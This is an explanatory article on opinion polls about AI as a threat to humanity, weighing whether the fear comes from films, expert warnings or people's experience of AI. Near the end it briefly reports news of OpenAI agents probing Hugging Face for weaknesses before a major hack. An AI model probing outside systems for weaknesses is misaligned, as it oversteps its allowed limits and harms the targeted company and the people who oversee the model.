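# Public fear of AI in opinion polls, and whether it comes from fiction or from expert warnings

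## The claim about fiction and the "Scary Robots" survey

For about a decade, pollsters in Britain and the United States have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity, and many people have said it could. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Researchers, politicians and company heads disagree about where this worry comes from. Some trace it to films such as *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet tries to wipe out the human race. Others trace it to news reports of warnings from the people who build AI, or to people's own experience of AI.

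The disagreement has a practical side. A minister who believes that voters are afraid of a film villain has a reason to discount their fear, and a minister who believes that they have been following the news does not. (Whether the fear is justified is another matter. People can pick up a true belief from a bad film.)

### Three explanations

The fiction explanation is that public fear of AI comes largely from films, television and novels. In the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and five colleagues wrote that the Terminator films had been "shaping the public perception of AI since 1984". Their report summarised four workshops with more than 150 experts and offered no poll or experiment to support that claim. British parliamentarians have taken up similar ideas. In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee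 on Artificial Intelligence thought that popular culture and the media would lead a non-specialist to picture a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions". According to Recruiter's *Public need to know AI is there for good, not evil* (2025), a cross-party group on employment heard that HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the Machines from *The Matrix* and the Cybermen from *Doctor Who* had influenced the public to fear technology that thinks for itself.

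Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also talks about science fiction, but it is less clear that he thinks fiction causes the public's fear of AI. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and warned policymakers against "science fiction". He was rejecting the fear as false, which leaves open how people came to have it. On a podcast that TechSpot covered in January 2026, he blamed "very well-respected people" for spreading a "science fiction narrative". Blaming experts brings him close to the rival account, that the fear comes from expert warnings.

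That rival is the expert-news explanation, that public fear of AI comes largely from news of warnings by researchers and company leaders. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interpreted a September 2026 Politico poll this way. About two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and only 26% thought the industry's warnings were a marketing stunt, so Landymore concluded that the public "is buying what AI leaders are saying". But agreement between the public and company leaders does not show that the public got its view from them. Someone who has believed machines are dangerous since seeing a film at age twelve would give the pollster the same answers.

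The experience explanation is the claim that public fear of AI comes largely from using AI products or seeing their effects. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reported a Gallup finding that seems to fit: people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. But wealthy countries may also differ from poorer ones in the films people watch and the news they read, so the comparison cannot show that daily use causes the fear.

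The three explanations can each be partly true, and their sources overlap. The BBC's *AI threats* (2023) describes a British television presenter interviewing a researcher who had just warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. To make sense of the warning, the presenter said, "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet". The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the warning, had used Pixar's *WALL-E* to illustrate one of the dangers. The Royal Society noted that many British newspapers and websites illustrate stories about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator, so readers see the expert and the film villain together.

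### What each explanation predicts

Suppose researchers ask people to say in their own words what AI brings to mind. If fear of AI comes from fiction, frightened people should fairly often mention films, robots and rebellions. If it comes from news coverage of experts, they should mention scientists, company heads and whatever those people have lately been warning about. If it comes from experience, they should mention jobs, chatbots' mistakes and fake videos.

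The explanations also imply different timing. Films about murderous machines have been around for decades, so fear based on them should be old and fairly steady, with at most a brief rise after a big release. Fear based on news of expert warnings should jump after prominent ones, and fear based on experience should grow as AI products spread. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023 this worry has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. That would be odd if films were the only cause.

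Another way to test the explanations is to compare people. If fiction causes the fear, people who watch a lot of films about dangerous AI should be more afraid than otherwise similar people who do not. The other two explanations imply the same of people who follow AI news and of people who use AI or have lost work to it. Such comparisons are difficult because of confounders, which are traits, such as age or interest in technology, that affect both what people watch and what they fear. Technology enthusiasts may watch more science fiction and also worry less, in which case a simple comparison would make the films appear to reduce fear. People who have seen no such films are also scarce. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several films about AI.

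Experiments avoid confounders by randomly assigning what participants see. If fiction causes fear of AI, a random half of participants shown a clip from *The Terminator* should end up more afraid than the other half. Researchers could test the other explanations by replacing the clip with an expert's warning or an hour with a chatbot. Even a clear result would show only that a source can produce fear, not how much of the public's existing fear it produced.

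### How to read the polls

Much of the evidence comes from opt-in panels, which are pools of volunteers. A pollster draws a sample from the pool, then weights it to match the population. If young men make up 5% of the sample and 10% of the country, for example, each young man's answer counts double. Weighting corrects for traits the pollster has measured, but people who join online panels may still be more at ease with technology than their neighbours of the same age and sex.

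Pollsters usually give a margin of error, the range within which chance alone could have moved a figure. For a random sample of about 1,000 people, it is roughly three percentage points either way. A panel of volunteers is not a random sample, so its true uncertainty is larger, though nobody knows exactly how much larger.

Most poll questions come with a list of answers. An open question asks respondents to write in their own words. Open answers are harder to count because someone has to read them and sort them into categories, but the pollster has not suggested any answers.

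### The "Scary Robots" survey

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a British sample both kinds of question in *Scary Robots*. Cave and Dihal worked at the University of Cambridge and Coughlan at the BBC. The market research company GfK ran an online panel of more than 20,000 people for the BBC and invited all of them to take the survey. About one in twenty (1,078) completed it, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the UK population. Few respondents feared technology in general, with 1% choosing "technology scares me" from a list of statements about technology in their lives.

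The survey took its content from a framework that *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) drew from 300 works. The framework has four pairs, each made up of a hope and a related fear. People hope that machines will free them from work (Ease), and fear that nobody will need them any more (Obsolescence). They hope for much longer lives (Immortality), and fear losing their human identity in the process (Inhumanity). A machine that meets every desire (Gratification) might leave people with no use for each other (Alienation). AI built to gain power over others (Dominance) might turn on its builders (Uprising). In each pair, the difference between the hope and the fear is whether humans stay in control.

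Each of the eight is a narrative, a short, widely shared account of what AI will do to people, found in fiction, news or conversation. Cave and colleagues put each into one sentence and showed all eight to respondents in random order, without saying which were hopes and which were fears. They asked respondents whether they had heard each narrative, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true, again out of 10. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 and "thought it likely" a score of 8 to 10.

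| Narrative | What respondents read, in brief | Recognised it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | AI transforms medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | AI enhances bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | Computers do more tasks and make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
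| Obsolescence (fear) | Over-reliance on machines, which replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification (hope) | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | People come to prefer AI's company to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | Smarter weapons strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | Computers become more powerful than humans | 44% | 45% | 30% |

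Uprising is the narrative closest to *The Terminator*. Of the respondents, 44% had heard it, 45% were concerned about it and 30% thought it likely. Those figures are high for a survey that predates both ChatGPT and the expert warnings of 2023, and they count against any version of the other two explanations in which the fear began with those events. But respondents read only a mild description, that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us", with no mention of rebellion or deaths, so they could worry about it without expecting extinction.

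Recognizing the Uprising narrative also does not mean recognizing a film plot. Cave and Dihal had built the framework from non-fiction as well as fiction, and the survey question asked whether people had heard the narrative "in the media or in conversation". Someone who had seen *The Terminator* would answer yes, as would someone who had read an interview with a worried scientist or heard the idea from a relative.

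The best-known of the eight narratives were not the most worrying, although one might expect them to be if fear came from hearing frightening stories. Only a fifth of respondents had heard of Alienation, yet it concerned as many people as Obsolescence, which more than half had heard of. Recognition was much more closely related to perceived likelihood, as people tended to expect the futures they had already heard about, pleasant or not. Eight data points are too few to support a firm conclusion. Comparing individuals would be more informative, but Cave and colleagues do not report whether people who recognised Uprising were more worried about it than people who did not.

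The survey's statement for Obsolescence mistakenly covered relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with Alienation. The researchers attribute this to an oversight, but it makes the two 51% figures hard to interpret separately. The paper also reports that "most respondents" found four narratives likely (Ease, Dominance, Obsolescence and Uprising), although the highest figure in the table is 48%. For each of the four, more people gave a high score than a low one. For Uprising, 30% gave a high score and 16% a low one, while about half of the sample gave a middle score or none.

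### Who had heard of Uprising

Men recognised Uprising more often than women, by 48.0% to 39.3%. Respondents with higher incomes and more education also recognised it more often than those with lower incomes and less education, by 47.1% to 38.7%. Age made no significant difference.

The class gap surprised Cave and colleagues because British tabloids, whose readers are poorer, often put a picture of the Terminator next to even harmless news about AI. If those pictures were spreading the narrative, poorer respondents should have recognised it more often. But better-off respondents also recognised the Ease narrative more often, by almost the same margin (56.2% to 47.9%). They may simply have heard more about AI in general, in which case the gap would have little to do with killer robots.

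The researchers suggested that the gap between men and women arose because science fiction has been aimed at adolescent boys for most of its history. Beth Singler, who worked with Cave and Dihal on the Royal Society report, makes a similar point in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, where she describes most AI stories as "written for and by young, white men". The idea is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it, since the questionnaire had no item on films or books. The widest gap the paper reports between the sexes was for Dominance, which 36.9% of men and 22.8% of women had heard of. Smarter weapons are common in both science fiction and defence news, so an interest in military affairs would explain that gap about as well.

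### What people wrote in their own words

Before showing respondents the narratives or a definition of AI, Cave and colleagues asked how they would describe AI to a friend. Of those who had heard of AI, 622 wrote an answer. In 42% of the answers, people described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding. The researchers counted these as plausible definitions, and the share was higher than they had expected. Another 156 people (25%) mentioned robots. Although the question had not asked about feelings, 7.7% expressed anxiety. Most of these, 36 people, wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

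Fourteen people mentioned fiction, about 2% of those who answered. Six named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its name with the thing they had to describe. *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* got two mentions each, and *I, Robot* and *Star Wars* got one each.

The low count is ambiguous. It seems to weaken the fiction explanation, which would lead one to expect people to mention films, but the question asked only what AI is. It did not ask what was frightening about AI or where respondents had picked up the idea, and people forget where they picked up most of their ideas. Some of the 156 who wrote about robots may have been thinking of a film, and others of a car factory. A high count would have been ambiguous too, because people use the Terminator as shorthand for worries they got elsewhere, as the television presenter did with the researcher's warning. Cave and colleagues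 drew no conclusion from the fourteen answers.

Respondents named different culprits when another open question asked why they felt unable to influence how AI develops, as some 62% did. They wrote that nobody consults them, that companies will go ahead regardless, or that technology cannot be stopped. One complained that governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". The powers they had in mind were human, though they were explaining a lack of influence rather than fear.

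In July 2019 Kelley and colleagues, most of them at Google, asked 10,005 people in eight countries a more relevant question, about the emotions they associated with the term AI. Some respondents mentioned fiction. An Australian thought AI might be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". In an open answer elsewhere in the survey, an American asked whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, since "It ALWAYS ends badly". It is impossible to tell how common such answers were, because the researchers combined their categories for Skynet or the Terminator, science fiction, and titles and characters into a broad group, "Futuristic", which also included answers that merely called AI advanced or mentioned the future. This group made up 24.4% of respondents. People can evidently associate AI with the future without being frightened by it. The group was largest in South Korea, at 38%,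 where only 14% gave an answer that counted as worried. In the United States, 19% gave a futuristic answer and 30% a worried one.

Cave and colleagues had called for research into the sources of people's hopes and fears. Kelley and colleagues partly took this up by asking people who had heard of AI where they had learned about it in the past twelve months. Respondents could choose more than one source; 45% chose social media, 42% television reports and commentaries, and 40% films or television shows. Fiction and news thus reached about the same share of respondents, no doubt often the same people, but the answers do not show whether either source frightened them. Only 13% had learned about AI by using AI products, but the survey took place more than three years before the release of ChatGPT.

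## Polls on AI and human extinction, 2016 to 2026

In September 2026, after the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, several pollsters asked Americans about AI ending the human race or threatening its survival. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of respondents were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

The London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults, in a poll for Politico, how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The poll's "two-thirds" figure includes the people who saw only a moderate risk, and without them it is 37%.

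CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. That is close to the plot of *The Terminator*, though harm can be far less severe than extinction. YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity.

Other recent polls put the worried share as low as 16%. Much of the gap comes from how pollsters ask.

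### How the question changes the answer

YouGov usually asks about extinction by asking how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Some respondents may answer based on how likely they think this is, and others based on how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably answer "very concerned". In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 Americans both how concerned they were and how likely they thought it was. The ambiguity made little difference, since 46% were at least somewhat concerned and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely.

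Polls on how likely this outcome is can give very different results, however. In an autumn 2025 poll that Android Central covered, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity". The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought extinction from AI likely. The difference between registered voters and other adults probably doesn't explain a 26-point gap. In the earlier poll, majorities also thought other dramatic predictions likely, such as AI curing cancer and machines escaping human control, so respondents may have fallen into a habit of saying yes.

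The April 2023 poll covered nine possible causes of extinction. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of respondents, a pandemic 53%, climate change 52%, AI 46%, an act of God 42%, an asteroid 37%, a worldwide inability to have children 31% and an alien invasion 25%. Alien invasions are as much a staple of film as murderous computers, so if films were enough to make people fear extinction, about as many people should worry about aliens as about AI. Films could still contribute to the difference, because a film seems to frighten people more when the thing in it exists. But then news and experience contribute too, since they are how people learn that AI exists and is getting more capable.

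People also report more concern when a poll names a cause. Before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. That is fewer than were concerned about AI ending the human race, and far fewer than for nuclear weapons, even though the general question covers both. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general case that includes it. Either a film or a news report could make such a story easy to picture.

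Few people choose AI when they have to choose between threats. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, robots or AI 16%, zombies 3%, and aliens 2%. Two months earlier, 43% of respondents in another YouGov poll had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

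Even people who expect the worst rarely treat it as urgent. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. In Britain, YouGov (2023) found that 17% of people thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. A fear like this, which people report when a pollster brings it up and otherwise ignore, might well come from a half-remembered film, but it might also come from a news story about something that may happen in twenty years.

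The word "threat" can also refer to different dangers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government using AI. This is consistent with the CBS finding that most people worry about AI acting on its own, because a person can worry about both but worry more about people using AI to cause harm.

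### The AI Policy Institute

Many of the polls that campaigners quote come from the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank launched in 2023 to argue for regulation against catastrophic risks. It announced in a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, that it would "both gauge and shape public opinion" and use the results to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its communications firm, Slingshot, later wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* that the findings had "created a permission structure for policymakers" to push for regulation.

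YouGov conducted the first poll, of 1,001 voters, in July 2023. It found that 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In April YouGov's own question had produced 46%. Opinion had probably not moved 30 points in three months. It is much easier to agree that something "could eventually" pose a threat than to say that one is concerned about it, and Quinnipiac, a university poll, got a similar 73% in 2026 by asking what future AI "could potentially" do. So the 76% is believable as an answer to that question, as long as nobody reads it as the share of Americans who are afraid. (The press release also gives two figures, 83% and 86%, for voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.)

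Critics say that polling like this leads respondents. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes for AI Panic News, accuses AI safety groups in general of testing messages to manipulate the public, according to Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes a related charge against another pollster, Blue Rose Research, but accepts that the public's anxieties about AI are not manufactured.

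Some of the AI Policy Institute's questions do seem leading. *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reported that 46% of voters would rather address "powerful unknown threats" and 22% "weaker known near term threats". If the questionnaire used those adjectives, the wording strongly favored the first answer. In June 2026, 84% agreed with a statement that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. A voter who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it had no way to say so.

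The institute has responded by testing other wordings. In a poll on cybersecurity rules, AI Policy Institute (2025) gave respondents the case for and against before asking whom they agreed with; 64% sided with the supporters and 15% with the opponents. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared eight ways of asking 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The respondents came from opt-in panels supplied by the company Cint, and the institute wrote all eight versions, so the wordings could share a slant. Still, a majority that appears under all eight wordings is probably real. That majority supports regulation, though, and none of the versions asked about extinction.

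### Trends since 2016

Polls taken years apart can show a change in opinion only if the pollster has kept the question the same. Three series have kept their questions nearly the same. YouGov has asked Britons since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are about AI ending the human race. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the third series, a Pew Research Center question on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned or more excited.

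| Year | Britain: AI among the likeliest causes of extinction | US: concerned about AI ending the human race | US: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | | |
| 2021 | | | 37% |
| 2022 | 7% | | 38% |
| 2023 | 17% | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 52% |
| 2024 | | | 51% |
| 2025 | | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 50% |
| 2026 | | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (September) | 52% |

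The British figure hardly changed for six years, then rose ten points between February 2022 and June 2023. AI was the only threat on the list whose figure rose. Britons were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, so AI seems to have moved up the ranking without making people more pessimistic about the future overall.

YouGov also asks Britons whether the government should have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. In 2023, 64% said yes, 20 points more than a year before and 37 more than in 2016. Support had therefore already risen from about 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022, before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023. The pandemic may have made people keener on contingency plans of every kind.

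The American series begins too late to show whether concern jumped in 2023. YouGov (2023) first asked the question on 3 April, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. The poll mentioned the letter's "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction, which could have inflated the answers. Later that month, YouGov moved the item about the pause to after the extinction question, made several other changes, and again found 46% concerned. By November, concern was 43% (YouGov, 2023).

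The figure had dropped to 37% by March 2025, and YouGov (2025) then found 43% in June. It is hard to tell whether this six-point rise is real. If each poll has a margin of error of 4 points, the margin on the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The rise only just exceeds that, and the published percentages are rounded. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* makes the rise more credible, since it gives 36% for the same wording in late 2024. Averaging the two low readings reduces their margin to about 2.8 points, and the rise becomes 6.5 points with a margin of about 4.9. The earlier fall, from 46% to 37%, is too large for sampling error of this kind to explain.

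The Pew figure jumped 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since, even while YouGov's extinction figure dropped. People can be wary of AI in daily life, for instance because of jobs, without thinking about extinction.

### Timing and the three explanations

News is a more plausible explanation than films for why the share of Britons naming AI more than doubled between February 2022 and June 2023. The Center for AI Safety's statement, which set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, appeared shortly before the June poll, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that people "will be concerned by the reports". The Terminator films were equally familiar on both dates, so they cannot by themselves explain the rise. *M3GAN*, a film about a murderous robot doll, opened in January 2023 and may have contributed, but after four decades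 of such films the share in February 2022 was only 7%.

But ChatGPT had also come out during those fifteen months, and millions of people had tried it. YouGov mentioned both the new programs and the warnings when it explained the rise, and its data cannot separate their effects. The timing doesn't entirely rule out fiction as a cause either. News of a warning may remind people of a film they had stopped thinking about, and journalists often encourage the association. Even in October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) introduced the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction".

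The American figures do not fit any simple version of the expert-news explanation well. Concern fell slightly between the April and November polls of 2023, even though the Center for AI Safety published its statement between them. Perhaps the open letter had already had its effect by April. The later fall to 37% would fit the explanation if warnings had become less prominent in the news, but the polls did not record what respondents had read or heard. The experience explanation fits that fall less well, because AI products were spreading throughout the period. It fits general opinion of AI better, since the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

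Few pollsters had asked the same question shortly before the warnings of September 2026, so it is hard to use those warnings as another test of the effect of news. Quinnipiac's 73% cannot be compared with YouGov's 43% from 2025, or Politico's 63% with The Argument's 27% from June, because the wordings differ too much. In February and March 2026, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that question did not name AI, and naming a cause raises the percentage.

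One pollster, Quinnipiac, did ask the same question before and after the warnings, but about everyday life rather than extinction. In late September, 53% of Americans said AI would do them more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. If the warnings frightened people, they had little effect on how people viewed AI in daily life. YouGov did ask liberals and conservatives about the end of humanity, but its earlier poll was in 2023, so liberals could have changed their minds at any time in the three years between polls.

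Even if the change could be dated to September, its cause would still be unclear. The warnings came at the same time as reports of AI systems misbehaving. The Express Tribune's story about the Politico poll linked to another about OpenAI agents that had probed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for weaknesses before a major hack. A reader who became frightened that week might have been reacting to what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said or to what his company's software had done.

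### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023 slightly more conservatives (45%) than liberals (42%) were worried about AI ending humanity. Since then the worry has grown only among liberals. Films are a poor explanation for this, since both groups grew up with the same ones and there is no obvious reason they would start to frighten liberals after 2023. The split is weaker evidence against the idea that fiction produced the worry both groups already had in 2023. Worry among conservatives has stayed at 44% or 45%, roughly as one would expect if people had picked up the fear long ago.

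The split does not clearly support the expert-news explanation either, because conservatives could read the same warnings, though they may have trusted them less. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and people often adopt the views of politicians they already support when a subject is unfamiliar. News of a warning would then still affect opinion, but the effect would depend on who else had commented on it. The makeup of the group who call themselves liberal may also have changed since 2023.

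The gap is smaller in most other polls, though they measure party or vote instead of ideology. Politico found that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed with its statement about losing control of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found relatively little partisan division over AI in 2026. The gap widens when the question is about strong feeling. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

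The order was reversed in YouGov's August 2025 poll, where 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose robots or AI from a list of extinction causes. This doesn't necessarily mean Democrats were less afraid of AI, since respondents could pick only three causes and 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

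## Surveys comparing people by what they watch and read

Most of the polls on extinction recorded what people fear but not what they watch or read. A few academic surveys recorded both. Researchers ask people how often they watch science fiction and follow the news, and what they think of AI, then check whether the answers are correlated. To account for other differences between people, they usually run a regression, which estimates how much attitudes differ between frequent and infrequent viewers of similar age, sex, education and so on. A regression can adjust only for traits the researchers measured.

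### Science fiction viewers and support for AI

An American survey from March 2020 found that frequent viewers of science fiction were friendlier to AI than people who did not watch it, although they should be warier if fiction explains public fear. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that 67% of frequent viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who did not watch science fiction. Avid viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society.

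Those percentages are not adjusted for confounders. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used the same survey and adjusted for them in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. The National Opinion Research Center had interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020, and it interviewed 1,205 of them again that autumn. Respondents rated how often they watched science fiction films and shows on a four-point scale from "less than a few times a month" to "nearly every day". They used the same scale for how often they followed technology news and talked about technology with people they knew. The researchers averaged three answers, about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

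They also asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI and searched the answers for two frames (storylines people use to make sense of a subject). In the "social progress" frame, AI is a tool for improving life. In the "Pandora's box" frame, it gets out of control or brings catastrophe. The table gives the associations after adjusting for confounders. An odds figure above 1 means an answer became more common with each step.

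| | Each step up in science fiction viewing | Each step up in technology news |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI, March 2020 | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.11 |
| Support in autumn 2020, allowing for support in March | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| Odds of a "social progress" answer | × 1.19 (not significant) | × 1.27 |
| Odds of a "Pandora's box" answer | × 0.90 (not significant) | × 1.34 |
| Odds of mentioning science fiction | × 1.32 | × 0.83 |

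(The paper prints 10.02 where the table has 1.32. That must be a misprint, because the coefficient of 0.28 beside it works out at 1.32.)

After Brewer and colleagues controlled for other traits, science fiction viewers were not clearly friendlier or more hostile to AI. They were more likely to think of science fiction when they thought of AI, but no more likely to think of disaster. The second row is the better test of cause because it shows whether people who watched more in March had changed their minds more by the autumn. The difference between the lowest and highest steps was 0.06 points for science fiction and 0.30 for technology news.

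Answering in their own words, 13% of respondents gave a Pandora's box answer, 11% mentioned science fiction and 9% gave a social progress answer. Only 56 people, about 3% of the sample, wrote about AI taking over or ending the world, and 35 named the Terminator or Skynet. The 11% is well above the 2% who mentioned fiction in "Scary Robots", probably because this survey asked what comes to mind, which invites associations, whereas "Scary Robots" asked people to describe AI. Just 1% combined science fiction with a Pandora's box answer, but many people wrote only a word or two, and someone who writes "Terminator" is presumably not thinking of a helpful machine. People who mentioned science fiction still supported AI about as much as everyone else, while support was 0.26 points lower among those who gave a Pandora's box answer.

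People who followed technology news supported AI more, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that expert warnings in the news cause public fear. Brewer and colleagues attributed this support to the tone of the coverage. Of 114 stories about AI in major American outlets between March and October 2020, 55% used the social progress frame and 33% the Pandora's box frame. If the tone of the news does affect people's views, coverage full of warnings could have made them more afraid after 2023, but a survey from 2020 cannot show whether it did.

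One of the paper's results does fit the fiction explanation. Among the keenest science fiction viewers, those who regularly talked about technology had a predicted support score of 1.77 in the autumn, while those who never did scored 2.65. Among people who did not watch the genre, talking about technology made little difference. Brewer and colleagues suggest that menacing films give people more to talk about than benign ones, and that these conversations strengthen opposition. But the result for science fiction combined with technology news pointed the other way. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans scored 2.89 and non-viewers 2.30. All the combinations the researchers tried explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in attitudes, so neither result should be given much weight.

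### Fear instead of support

In May 2015, the Chapman Survey of American Fears asked 1,541 people how afraid they were of artificial intelligence, of robots that make their own decisions, of robots replacing workers and of people trusting AI to do work. The respondents came from a panel that the pollster had recruited by random dialling and from postal addresses. About 26% counted as afraid. Respondents who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid, even after allowing for sex, age, education, income and employment.

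This result hardly conflicts with the Delaware finding, though it appears to point the opposite way, because the link between viewing and fear was so weak. The correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and viewing accounted for 0.4% of the variation in fear. In a sample of 1,500, even a link that weak can be statistically significant. The viewing question also grouped science fiction with fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so some of the people counted as science fiction viewers may have been horror fans. Fear of robots and AI was much more strongly correlated with fear of drones (0.36), loneliness (0.25) and unemployment (0.23). Some people seem to be more fearful in general, and the analysis of science fiction did not adjust for that.

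### Getting information about AI from entertainment

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. When asked what AI can do, 228 people (19%) chose "take over the world", an answer close to the plot of *The Terminator*. Respondents also said where they got their information about AI; 572 ticked the news and 560 ticked entertainment. Those who ticked entertainment were no more likely than the rest to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that it could replace human jobs, but those who ticked the news were also more likely to believe this, by almost the same margin.

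Nader and colleagues did find a link with how realistic people thought the films were. Of those who considered AI in entertainment realistic, 24% believed it could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who considered it unrealistic. The paper puts the probability of a result like this arising by chance at about 1 in 200. Calculated from the paper's counts for those two groups, the probability is nearer 1 in 5, perhaps because the published calculation also included people with no view on realism. In any case, someone who already expects machines to take over will find *The Terminator* more realistic, so the belief could come first. Among respondents who took a side, 83% of those who thought the portrayals realistic were optimistic about AI, compared with 64% of those who thought them unrealistic. None of these comparisons adjusted for confounders.

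Before the survey, the researchers showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of film students, computer science students and university staff in Texas. The groups brought up bias, privacy and surveillance more often than doomsday. Only one participant thought a doomsday scenario was realistic. That person expected a system "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" to cause it by accident while trying to optimise some product. Some AI researchers give much the same warning, which differs from the plot of the film.

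### Fans choose what they watch

In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy asked 1,015 Americans in February 2024 about two technologies that do not exist, copying human minds into computers and making other planets habitable. People who watched science fiction more often were more supportive of both. For each step up a four-step viewing scale, support was 0.31 points higher for mind uploading and 0.16 points higher for transforming planets, on a scale from 0 to 4. People who followed science news were also more supportive. Viewers favored uploading even though some science fiction shows it going badly, as in the television series *Black Mirror*, where uploaded minds are kept as slaves and repeatedly electrocuted. People who love gadgets may choose to watch science fiction for that reason, so these results don't show that watching it increases support.

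Even a grim story may make a technology exciting, or people who like new technology may seek out both science fiction and science news. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The second possibility complicates every result about science fiction and AI, because fans' enthusiasm for technology could hide any fear that the films cause.

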